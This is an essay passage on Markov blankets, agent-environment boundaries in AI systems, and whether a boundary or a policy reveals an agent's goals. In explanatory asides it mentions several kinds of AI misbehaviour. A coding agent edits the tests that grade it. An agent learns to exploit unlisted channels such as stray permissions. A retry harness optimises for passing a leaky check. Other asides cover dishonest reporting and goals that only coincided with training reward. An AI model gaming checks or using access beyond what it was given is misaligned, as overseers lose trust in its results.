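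*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as part of its environment. The agent is an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, running inside a larger computation such as the Game of Life. A region's "boundary-space" is the set of cells outside it that one needs to know, along with the region itself, to compute the region's state a given number of steps later. A single cell in the Game of Life has a boundary-space of 8 cells for one step, 24 for two and 440 for ten. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if an automaton's boundary-space coincides with its input for some number of steps, the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partly hidden environment, which is how reinforcement learning usually describes an agent.

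The theorem assumes that nothing except the input affects the program, which is what the engineer wants to establish. The growth of the boundary-space also shows how much the length of a step matters. One message determines the chatbot's next state, but its state ten messages from now also depends on whatever in its users' lives will lead them to write the other nine.

Reinforcement learning also has an older convention, based on control instead of independence. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto place the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's absolute control, not its knowledge. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still find it hard to solve, so knowing the cube doesn't make it part of the solver. By this rule the engineer's agent ends at its output, because the model determines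 which words it produces, but the harness can refuse to carry out a command.

Taken literally, the convention would have the odd consequence of putting a deployed model's weights outside the agent, because the model usually can't change them. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents predict and control their surroundings, counts parameters, scratch memory and external memory under the agent's control as "agent-owned", and treats whatever the agent owns as something it can write and maintain. Frozen weights are parameters, so they count as agent-owned, but the model can't write to them. The paper does call shifting the boundary an architectural assumption about which bits the agent can reliably keep and reuse.

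Sutton and Barto also place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when the agent knows how it works, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. But a coding agent with permission to edit the tests that grade it can control its grading, even if a diagram places the reward outside the agent. The convention is a rule for setting up a learning problem properly, so breaking it produces a badly posed problem but doesn't reveal where the agent ends. Sutton and Barto allow the boundary to be in different places for different purposes, and several agents to operate within one complicated robot. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that even the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding.

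### What training leaves inside

The training data can't be dismissed as history if the question is what the program's internal variables reveal about the world. Let a fact be a fair bit, say whether a certain bridge is open to cars. The training text reports it correctly with probability 0.9, and training stores in the weights whatever the text reported. A user then spends an hour discussing recipes with the chatbot. The conversation has no connection with the bridge, so someone who knows every word of it is no closer to explaining why the weights and the bridge tend to agree. Given the conversation, they still share

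$$1 - H(0.9) = 1 - 0.469 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

The engineer's statistical claim about her text channel is therefore false in this example, as it is for any model that has learned something true that its users haven't yet mentioned.

The claim holds if the training text is added to the blanket. Once the text is known, the stored copy gives no further information about the bridge, so the 0.53 bits fall to zero. But the text isn't at the edge of the running program. It may be in an archive elsewhere, or the company may have deleted it.

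Conversation can also remove some or all of the dependence between the weights and the bridge. If the user asks about the bridge and the chatbot always repeats what its weights contain, the reply copies what the text reported, so conditioning on the transcript alone makes the weights and the bridge independent. If the chatbot repeats the stored bit only 80% of the time, because of the random draw, the reply matches the actual state of the bridge with probability 0.74, and 0.36 bits of mutual information remain. So whether the interface is a blanket can depend on what people talked about.

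One of the engineer's two options is to treat the weights as a known constant, which shares no information with anything because it never varies. This is sensible for many purposes, since the company knows which weights it is running. But the interface then no longer screens the weights off from anything, so the claim that it is a Markov blanket no longer covers what the program learned in training.

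She can instead give up the statistical claim and keep the causal one. The weights stay fixed during use, so the present state of the bridge doesn't help predict their next state, and the one-step condition still holds. If the council closes the bridge tomorrow, the stored bit won't change until somebody retrains the model or tells it. Only the whole-history condition depends on when she starts the record, because it requires independent starting states. Here it fails if the record begins at deployment, and holds if the record begins before training and includes the training text.

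### A file that two parties can write to

The second example concerns outputs. Suppose the agent and its user can both write to a file. Each independently writes 1 with probability one half. The file contains a 1 if either of them writes 1, and a 0 otherwise.

Someone opens the file and finds a 1. That happens three times in four, and the agent writes 1 half the time, so the chance that the agent wrote 1 is

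$$\frac{1/2}{3/4} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If the observer then learns that the user wrote 1, that is enough to explain the file, and the chance that the agent wrote 1 falls back to 1/2. If the user wrote 0, the agent must have written the 1, so the chance rises to 1. On average, the user's bit carries 0.19 bits of information about the agent's bit when the file is known, and none when it isn't. The user's bit is in the agent's blanket because it is a co-parent of the file, just as the doctor's hammer was in the patient's blanket.

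Coding agents often work on files that people are also editing, and some agents keep notes that their users can correct. *RefactorBench* allows for this by calling an agent "stateful" if it depends on accumulated actions and observations, even if the model did not generate all of them.

A simple fix is to place the boundary at the agent's write command instead of at the file. Someone who has seen the command knows what the agent wrote, so the user's bit adds no information. Recording the author of each entry in the file would work equally well. Engineers will therefore rarely meet the problem if they log commands, but they will if they inspect only the finished file.

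The repair does not settle whether the notes are part of the agent. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, a notes file that only the agent can change could count as part of the agent. Once the user gets permission to edit it, the agent no longer has absolute control over the file, so it counts as outside the agent even though its contents have not changed.

### Many cuts through one system

Even if the engineer repairs her interface, it will not be the only Markov blanket, and the nearest others are inside the model. In a feed-forward network, each layer computes its values only from the layer before it. If we know the weights and all the values in one layer, the input gives no further information about anything that comes later. Every complete layer is therefore a Markov blanket between what precedes it and what follows it.

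An incomplete cut through the network can fail to screen later layers from the input. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, the first layer copies each into its own neuron, and the second layer computes whether they differ. A cut through both neurons screens the second layer from the input. If the cut includes only one neuron, the second layer still carries a full bit of information about the input beyond what that neuron provides, because knowing one bit gives no information about whether the two differ.

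A complete cut through a transformer, the design behind today's language models, has to cover two routes that information takes. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe both in *Where is the Mind?*. A vector for the current token (a word or piece of a word) passes up through a stack of blocks, each of which updates it. Each block also retrieves information about earlier tokens from a store called the KV cache. A cut halfway up the stack that includes only the current vector misses the second route, because the upper blocks still draw on the cache entries stored for them.

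Beckmann and Butlin give figures for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 blocks. When it processes token 101, it draws on 64,000 streams of information from the previous 100 tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. The model can be cut in 81 places, counting one below the first block and one above the last. To be a Markov blanket, a cut above block 40 must include the 32,000 streams that feed the upper half. With those included, it is as good a blanket as a cut anywhere else.

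The cache also shows how the statistical claim differs from the causal one. A model's weights and the text so far determine the contents of the cache, apart from tiny rounding differences. Someone who knows both therefore learns nothing more from the cache, and the text seems to separate the model's earlier processing from its later processing. Beckmann and Butlin tested the causal side in a small experiment on the model Qwen 3 32B. They gave it a conversation in which it had drifted into calling itself conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the cached values at the tokens of its own past replies by about 15% in 16 layers, along a direction associated with the ordinary assistant character. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a language model every time with the altered cache. On a wider set of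 questions, the change lowered its average score for the conscious-sounding character from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

They call these results preliminary, but one clear case is enough to establish the basic point. Something influenced the reply without passing through the text, so the text is a statistical boundary but not a causal one.

There are just as many cuts further out:

| Inside the line | What crosses it |
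|---|---|
| The upper half of the model | the current vector and the cached streams |
| The model | context in, output text out |
| The model and its harness | user messages and tool results in, replies and commands out |
| The model, harness and tools | traffic between the tools and other computers |
| A team of agents with a shared workspace | traffic between the whole team and everyone else |

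Each of these lines meets the one-step condition if the isolation there is good. Researchers choose among them based on the work they want to do. *Aviary* (2024), a set of environments for training language agents on scientific tasks, counts memory retrieval and internal reasoning as part of the agent, so that training can improve them along with the weights. It counts only interactions with the external environment as actions, and notes that earlier work had treated retrieval and reasoning as internal actions. The environment's state includes the file system, the installed packages and even the hardware, but the agent sees only the messages that its code prints.

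*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) makes the same point about ordinary reinforcement learning. A program may shrink each observation before it reaches the learner, and a researcher can assign that step to the agent or to the environment. If the researcher's view of the environment includes the state of its pseudorandom number generator, events that looked random become predictable. So whether the environment counts as random can depend on where the researcher draws the boundary.

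As an example of a group of agents, de Vries describes three robots playing football. Each robot has its own blanket, made up of camera images, signals from teammates, movements and gestures. The team can also count as a single agent, whose blanket consists only of the sensors and motors that interact with the ball, the pitch and the opponents. The passing lanes between the robots are external to each robot but internal to the team.

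De Vries states three conditions for this: the robots must influence one another only through their blankets and the space they share, each robot's inference must run faster than the exchanges between robots, and the team as a whole must settle into a stable statistical pattern. De Vries presents the football team as a sketch and doesn't claim to have derived the conditions for it. The first condition looks doubtful on a real pitch, since an opponent who steps into a passing lane changes one of the team's internal states directly, before any robot on the team has seen it. A team of software agents has the same problem only if outsiders can write to its workspace.

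*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes how a cell whose blanket lies inside an organism's can serve as an internal, sensory or active state of the organism. An agent that only reads web pages for the rest of its team could likewise be part of the team's sensory states. An agent can also be spread across several places. In *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents*, Thomas, Hashash and Saad (2026) propose pairing each robot or vehicle with a reasoning "twin" that runs partly with the machine and partly on servers in the mobile network. They propose using causal Markov blankets to set the twins' boundaries and determine which twins need to coordinate.

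None of these lines shows which side the agent is on. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an interface as a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. An agent is a rule that uses the history so far to assign probabilities to the next action, and an environment does the same for the next observation. Swapping the two sets therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. Conditional independence is symmetric too. The text channel screens the chatbot and its user from each other, so an observer with only the probabilities could take either for the agent.

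### Model, instance or persona

Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask which part of a language model, if any, could have beliefs or interests. They have proposed at least six answers, the last two by Beckmann and Butlin.

| Unit | What belongs to it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the function fixed by the design and the weights | it is abstract, never changes during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different ones |
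| Physical instance | the hardware running the model | one conversation can use many machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | the model as it runs in one conversation | a company may switch models partway through |
| Thread | successive virtual instances that take over one conversation | a new model can't use the old one's cache |
| Instance-persona | the part of a virtual instance in which one character is active | a new character inherits the old one's cached states |
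| Model-persona | the mechanisms that produce one character wherever the model runs | its separate conversations share no memories |

In this literature, a persona is a stable character with recognisable values and traits. Beckmann and Butlin take it seriously as a unit because researchers have found directions in a model's activations that control such characters. In one study they describe, researchers had three models play 275 roles and measured how the activations varied. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma 2, compared with eight in another model and 19 in the third. It is less certain that characters occupy separate regions in this space, which would support the persona views.

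Markov blankets are of little help in choosing among the units that actually run. The physical instance has perhaps the cleanest blanket, because a graphics processor has clear physical connections to the rest of the machine, yet it may contain parts of a hundred unrelated conversations. The mechanisms behind one persona may be running in data centres around the world with no contact between them, but together they still have a blanket, since even unrelated things can jointly have one. The model, as an abstract function, has no changing states to put inside a blanket, and only its running copies do.

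When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually receives only the transcript and rebuilds the cache from it. When a company switches to a different model, the new model also receives only the transcript. In both cases, for someone who knows the weights, the transcript separates what came before the change from what comes after.

Beckmann and Butlin find it plausible that a single virtual instance continues if the model stays the same, because it rebuilds almost the same internal states. A different model builds its own states. They illustrate this with a rhyme that the model Claude composed to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before writing the second line, Claude activated a feature for the word "rabbit", which steered the line towards that ending. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words but not the plan, and might finish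 with "habit". They conclude that a conversation that switches models probably hosts two minds in succession.

That conclusion may be right, but it has to come from comparing what is inside the blanket before and after the move, because the blanket is the same in both cases. The other criteria in this debate are also about what a unit does or contains. David Chalmers, who favours the thread, looks for something that persists through a conversation and has coherent beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman ask which unit's behaviour we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

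Jonathan Birch rejects the idea that anything lasts through the conversation, because he thinks the transcript and the shared weights connect its steps too thinly. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the cache connects the steps through thousands of streams. Both sides have a point once statistical claims are separated from causal ones. An observer can reconstruct the model's earlier states from the transcript and the weights, as Birch's picture suggests, but the running model draws on the cache, and changing the cache changes what the model writes. Other philosophers doubt that there is a single answer. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 paper in which Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts.

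### Channels that nobody specified

All the boundaries drawn so far rely on somebody's list of channels, and the list can be wrong. The best-known case is in Thompson (1997), *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, which used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a grid of cells, and software could set each cell to perform a simple logical function and connect to its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output, to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The cells had no clock to measure time with, and each reacted in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated.

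He began with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that configured the cells. A computer loaded each setting onto the chip, played it ten bursts of tone and scored how well the output distinguished them. The better settings then produced the next generation, with some mixing and mutation. After about 3,500 generations the output was nearly perfect, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. The run took two to three weeks.

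Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path of wires that could lead to the output and discarded all cells without one, which left about half. In a separate test, he held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each one constant if the circuit still performed as well. Holding most cells constant made no difference, but holding a few others constant made the circuit worse, even though they had no path to the output.

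According to the chip's specification, those cells were outside the working circuit and had no channel connecting them to it. Thompson thought they probably affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A Markov blanket based on the wiring diagram would have missed this influence. Thompson detected it by intervening on the chip, which is the kind of test a causal claim requires.

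In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave on its own. Some of the circuits that scored well were actually radio receivers that picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. An oscillator needs no input signal, so a list of its sensory states would have been empty, yet these circuits depended on signals from the computers.

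In both cases the selection process tested circuits on real hardware and rewarded whatever worked, including effects that the designers had left out of their description. Language model training instead adjusts the weights by calculating how each one affects the output through the specified arithmetic, which doesn't include electrical leaks between components. So I wouldn't expect ordinary training on text to produce anything like the evolved radio. An agent that learns by trial and error on real computers, with real tools, is closer to Thompson's situation. If a forgotten network permission or a readable temporary file helps it finish its tasks, training can reinforce its use, even though the channel is missing from the engineer's diagram.

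Checking for such channels one at a time may not be enough. Thompson found that holding any one of certain cells in a corner of the grid constant had too small an effect for his automatic test to detect, but holding them all constant made the circuit noticeably worse. He had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change to catch the occasional spike. An engineer who blocks each suspected channel in turn and sees no change in her agent's behaviour could similarly miss the combined effect of several weak influences.

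## Does having a Markov blanket say anything about a system's goals?

Suppose the engineer confirms that she has found every channel into and out of her agent, including those missing from her diagram. She then knows where influence enters and leaves. Some writers on the free energy principle think she can also infer something about what the agent is trying to do from the fact that it has a Markov blanket.

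### From a boundary to a preference

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) makes the boldest claim, that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a "rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'" that optimises "the evidence for its own existence". The argument starts from the result that an observer can describe such a system as if it inferred the causes of its sensory states. Its active states then appear to keep the system in its typical states. On this view, everything with a blanket has at least the goal of remaining what it is, and more specific goals serve that one.

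Active inference represents preferences as probabilities. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* equates a creature's most probable states with those typical of "the kind of creature that I am". Suppose a lizard spends 80% of the day with a body temperature near 35 degrees and 1% of it below 20. The surprisal, −ln p, is 0.22 for the warm state and 4.6 for the cold one, so a cold lizard lowers its surprisal by crawling into the sun. In the theory's terms, the lizard expects to be warm and acts to make that true. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes perception, action and learning as serving such "prior preferences".

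Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of an animal that can't swim. Its ancestors' relatives fell into rivers and drowned, so natural selection left it with the prior belief that "creatures like me are not found in water", and it keeps away from riverbanks.

However, a creature may not prefer what it usually experiences. If somebody keeps the lizard in an unheated cage, it will spend nearly all its time at 15 degrees. Those frequencies would imply that it prefers the cold, yet it would move under a lamp if it had one. A defender can answer that the relevant probabilities are those for that kind of creature, not for one unlucky individual. This is sensible, but it relies on facts about lizards and their ancestors that nobody could learn from the lizard's blanket.

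In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Giovanni Pezzulo and Michael Levin connect blankets with the size of a system's goals. They use the term "cognitive light cone" for how far those goals extend in space and time. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person may work to stabilise food prices in the next century. Groups of cells can have larger goals than their members, as when an axolotl's cells rebuild a lost limb. Pezzulo and Levin write that a system's blanket provides "a statistical measure of the scale of its Self", because it marks the region the system tries to manage.

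The light cone is a useful way to compare goals, but the blanket doesn't measure it. Two programs using the same text channel would have the same blanket, but their light cones would be very different if one were trying to finish its current reply and the other were trying to influence food prices ten years from now.

Kirchhoff and colleagues themselves warn against treating every system with a blanket as autonomous. Their example is two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam and synchronize. The beam is a blanket between them, and each pendulum's motion gives information about the other's, so the clocks meet the paper's definition of "mere active inference". "Adaptive active inference" requires a system to choose between actions using a model of what would happen under each. The pendulums have no such model, unlike the animal on the riverbank.

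This distinction is a good one, but it depends on a system's model of the future rather than on its blanket. Kirchhoff and colleagues connect the two by arguing that such models need many nested blankets. Even if they do, nested blankets aren't enough to give a system such a model. Every complete layer of a simple image classifier is a blanket, and the classifier has no model of the future.

### One interface, any policy

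There is a more general reason why a blanket can't reveal a goal. Let m be a program's memory, o its observations, a its actions and e the state of the outside world. The program's policy π determines its next action and memory from its present memory and observation. The environment μ determines the next observation and outside state from the present outside state and action. Assume independent noises and starting states. The probability of a complete history is then

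$$\Big[p(m_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t, m_{t+1} \mid m_t, o_t)\Big]\;\Big[p(e_0, o_0)\prod_t \mu(o_{t+1}, e_{t+1} \mid e_t, a_t)\Big].$$

No factor involves both the memory and the outside world, so the interface meets the whole-history condition for any policy π, whether π helps users, tricks them into revealing their passwords, or answers every message with "hello".

In terms of Bayes' rule, the blanket has probability 1 under every policy, so learning that it exists changes nothing:

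$$P(\pi \mid \text{blanket}) = \frac{P(\text{blanket} \mid \pi)\,P(\pi)}{P(\text{blanket})} = P(\pi).$$

If the engineer thought there was a 2% chance that her agent's goal was to steal passwords, proving that its text channel is a blanket should not change her estimate. The same is true of the one-step condition, because under every policy in this set-up, the outside can affect the memory only through an observation.

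The same-moment condition is less simple, since it can hold for one policy and fail for another. But it depends on what a system remembers and reveals, which is different from its goals. Suppose the program that stored its first reading of a hidden coin also reports on what it stored. An honest version repeats the reading, and a dishonest version always reverses it. Anyone who knows which version is running can work out the stored reading from the report, so both versions meet the same-moment condition once the report is part of the blanket.

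A defender could correctly object that the free energy account derives preferences from the whole probability distribution, and that independence is only one feature of that distribution. The distribution does contain information about behaviour, since policies that lead to different behaviour produce different distributions. But then the evidence about goals comes from the system's behaviour, and the blanket adds none.

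### Stones and steam engines

The shared goal of continuing to exist means little, since even a stone would have it. A stone has a surface and stays within a narrow range of states, so it has low surprisal, often for much longer than any animal. The two differ in how they respond to damage. An injured animal's blood clots, and it limps away and heals, while a broken stone stays broken. The animal's response is some evidence that it works to keep itself alive. We get that evidence by watching the animal after it is injured, not by finding a Markov blanket, since the stone has one too.

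A machine that responds to disturbances is a harder case. The Watt governor keeps a steam engine's speed steady with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the spinning balls swing outward and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. Philosophers have long used the governor as an example of sensible control without inner representation.

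Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, nevertheless describe it as an agent that infers. Their governor observes the angle ψ of its arms. It has a model in which the angle is a hidden state plus noise, and the hidden state returns very quickly to a value ψ₀. Minimising free energy under this model gives the rule

$$\dot{a} = -c\,(\psi - \psi_0),$$

where a is the governor's action and c is a positive constant. With a suitable choice of c, this is the textbook equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium. An observer can therefore say that the governor expects to see the angle ψ₀ and acts to see it.

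Baltieri and colleagues don't conclude that the governor has expectations. They think looking for the model inside the machine would be a category mistake, because the noise terms and the fast return to ψ₀ are the observer's assumptions. In a footnote, they add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

Their equations also show that the governor's supposed goal, oddly, changes with the load. At equilibrium, cos ψ₀ equals the load on the engine divided by a constant. If that ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.6, ψ₀ falls from 60 degrees to about 53, and the engine settles at a speed about 9% lower. An owner who wanted a constant speed would say the governor had partly failed. In the active-inference description it hasn't failed, because its preferred angle has changed too. If the preferred state is wherever the system settles, a system that settles will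 almost always count as reaching its goal.

*When does a control system compute?* (2026) argues that the governor, usually cited in this debate as a system that doesn't compute, does compute. But a pocket calculator also computes, and nobody needs to attribute goals to it. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) draws a more useful distinction, holding that the governor is best thought of as *being* a model of its environment, whereas brains *have* models. Researchers are justified in saying that a system has a model if this leads them to new, testable predictions, and the same standard would suit claims that a system has goals.

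Many defenders would say that they never meant to infer a system's goals from its Markov blanket. In 2013 Friston wrote only that internal states "will appear to" model their world and act on it. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* says that a thing "looks as if it infers" properties of its environment. According to *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022), active inference in the broad sense applies to anything that persists, while in a narrower sense it is a family of models of cognitive agents. Researchers who build such a model choose the agent's preferences and can then compare the agent's behaviour with a real animal's.

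This is a fair reply, and it answers most of the objections about stones and governors. But accepting it means dropping the claim that having a blanket is itself evidence about goals. If researchers supply the preferences, they need reasons other than the blanket for choosing them.

### One policy, several goals

Even if the engineer knew her agent's entire policy, meaning exactly what it would do in any situation, she couldn't determine its goal from that alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a policy into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a "planner", the rule that turns rewards into actions. The policy alone doesn't determine how to make the split.

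Two actions are enough to show this. Let an assistant either answer a request or decline it, and suppose that it always answers.

| Planner | Reward for answering | Reward for declining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | answers |
| Choose the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | answers |
| Answer, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | answers |

The assistant may like answering, hate answering but be perfectly bad at getting what it wants, or want nothing. Watching it in more situations won't show which is true, because the policy already specifies what it does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, since one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy.

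Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the odd rows. A program that looks for the lowest reward is hardly longer than one that looks for the highest, and a planner that ignores rewards can be paired with a trivial reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit the behaviour, while a realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is more complex. They concede that simplicity depends on the programming language and that part of their argument is only semi-formal. They conclude that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour needs "normative assumptions" that can't come from observation.

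Few people would take the second row seriously, because it is hard to see how a system that always did the worst thing by its own standards could arise. That is a good reason to reject the row, but it relies on a belief about how systems arise. Similarly, the engineer knows that training rewarded her agent for useful answers. This makes some goals more plausible than others, though a model can learn a goal that merely coincided with the reward during training.

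### Agents, devices and a mouse

Researchers who accept some such assumptions can ask the more tractable question of whether a goal helps to predict behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a "device", which reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, with describing it as an "agent", which does whatever serves some goal. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground wouldn't explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. Describing the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo as a device takes a long list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

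Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared descriptions of the triangle as a device, which chooses each move from its last move and what is in front of it, with descriptions of it as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons with occasional errors. They gave the two kinds of description equal prior odds and applied Bayes' rule. The table shows −ln of the probability that each kind assigns to a path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

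| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the odds are more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. Even the clumsy path counts as an agent's, because simple reactions would rarely lead to a balloon so hard to reach.

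These verdicts depend on which goals the observer considers. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A model of an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1 on this path, worse than the device model's 64.5, but a model of an agent that may change goals scored 30.3 (lower is better). The wall-following triangle might have had the goal of staying near walls, but the observer's list didn't include that goal. Orseau and colleagues also assume a "clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so somebody has to draw the boundary before the comparison starts.

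MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the same idea into a score. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. For each level of success that a cheese-seeking mouse could have, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse, and measure how much better it does than guessing. For one decision with n options, the score is

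$$\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \pi'(d \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\Big],$$

where s is what the mouse sees, d is what it does, and π′ ranges over those behaviours. Guessing gives an average log-probability of −0.69 and the best prediction gives −0.50, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give it a negative score instead, which amounts to assuming that a system pursues what it achieves.

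Two of their theorems do connect goals with boundaries. A system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect, so the engineer can rule out some goals if she knows where her agent's influence ends. The causal claim about an interface therefore gives limited information about goals, by showing which ones the agent could affect.

The other theorem uses the same d-separation test that is used to find blankets in a Bayesian network. Suppose a robot puts parcels on shelves and affects a customer only through its choice of shelf. The shelf then separates the robot's decisions from the customer, and by the theorem, the robot's score for goals about the shelf is at least as high as its score for goals about the customer. So its behaviour can't be better evidence that it cares about customers than that it cares about shelves.

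In the extreme case, the separating variable is the action itself. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for goals about its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal very little. This makes the chatbot's interface a particularly bad place to look for its goals. The engineer needs to choose a variable beyond the interface, such as whether a program runs or a customer gets a refund, and she could miss a goal if she doesn't measure the right one.

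### Tests on language models

A low score on a task can mean that a model lacks the goal or that it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities. Their measure is

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result at full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

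If random choices give a tower 15 centimetres high and the model's measuring skill would allow one of 17, a model that builds one of 16.5 scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its skill allows.

Everitt and colleagues gave each of eight models three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. The researchers tested the skills needed for the task separately, for instance by asking only for a block's height, and simulated what a model with those skills should achieve on the whole task. In another task, the software replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

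Most of the models scored below 1 on some tasks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored close to the maximum. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so we can't infer from their scores how current models would score, but the method still applies.

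Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through 300 grids to a goal square, one step at a time, with ten attempts at each grid. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating, mirroring or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

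Keys misled the agent even when it didn't need them. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one passing a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key.

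The model may want keys because it learned from games that they are worth having, or it may have misjudged whether it would need this one. To get beyond behaviour, Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. A wrong move that fits a wrong map is a sign of confusion rather than a different goal. The study covers one fairly small model in a toy world, but it shows what kind of evidence can separate two explanations that predict the same moves. The interface was the same in every run, with the model receiving a grid as text and returning a move.

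### A harness that keeps trying

Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence with a tower of blocks that collapses partway through, after which the model can give up or rebuild it. The model sees the collapse, so a decision to rebuild is its own, whereas many deployed agents persist in another way.

Suppose a model solves a certain task 30% of the time. The harness calls it, checks the result, and calls it again from scratch if it failed, up to ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

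$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

An outside observer sees a system that fails, tries again and nearly always succeeds, after about three calls on average. "It keeps trying until the task is done" predicts this behaviour very well, but the persistence belongs to the model and harness together. Each call starts without any record of earlier failures, and the model does the same thing on the tenth call as on the first. Most of the persistence comes from a loop that a programmer could write in a few lines.

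How much repeated calls help depends on how independent the attempts are. If the model always solves the same 30% of such tasks and never the rest, the larger system is just as persistent, but ten calls succeed no more often than one.

The larger system's goal also depends on the check. Suppose the check accepts every correct answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones. Each call then produces an accepted answer with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. Within ten calls, the system gets an answer accepted about 98% of the time, but an accepted answer is right only about 90% of the time. Although the model hasn't changed, "it tries to pass the check" now describes the system better than "it tries to solve the task".

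A good Markov blanket can be drawn through the text that enters and leaves the model, or around the model and its harness together. The conditional independence holds equally well at both boundaries, but different goals fit the two systems. Anyone who asks what "the agent" wants has to say which system they mean. Philosophers who look for beliefs and interests in language models face the same choice among candidate units.

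### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Following earlier work, they say an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a prior choice. Together, these choices form a "reference frame", and a Markov blanket is one way to specify the system's boundary.

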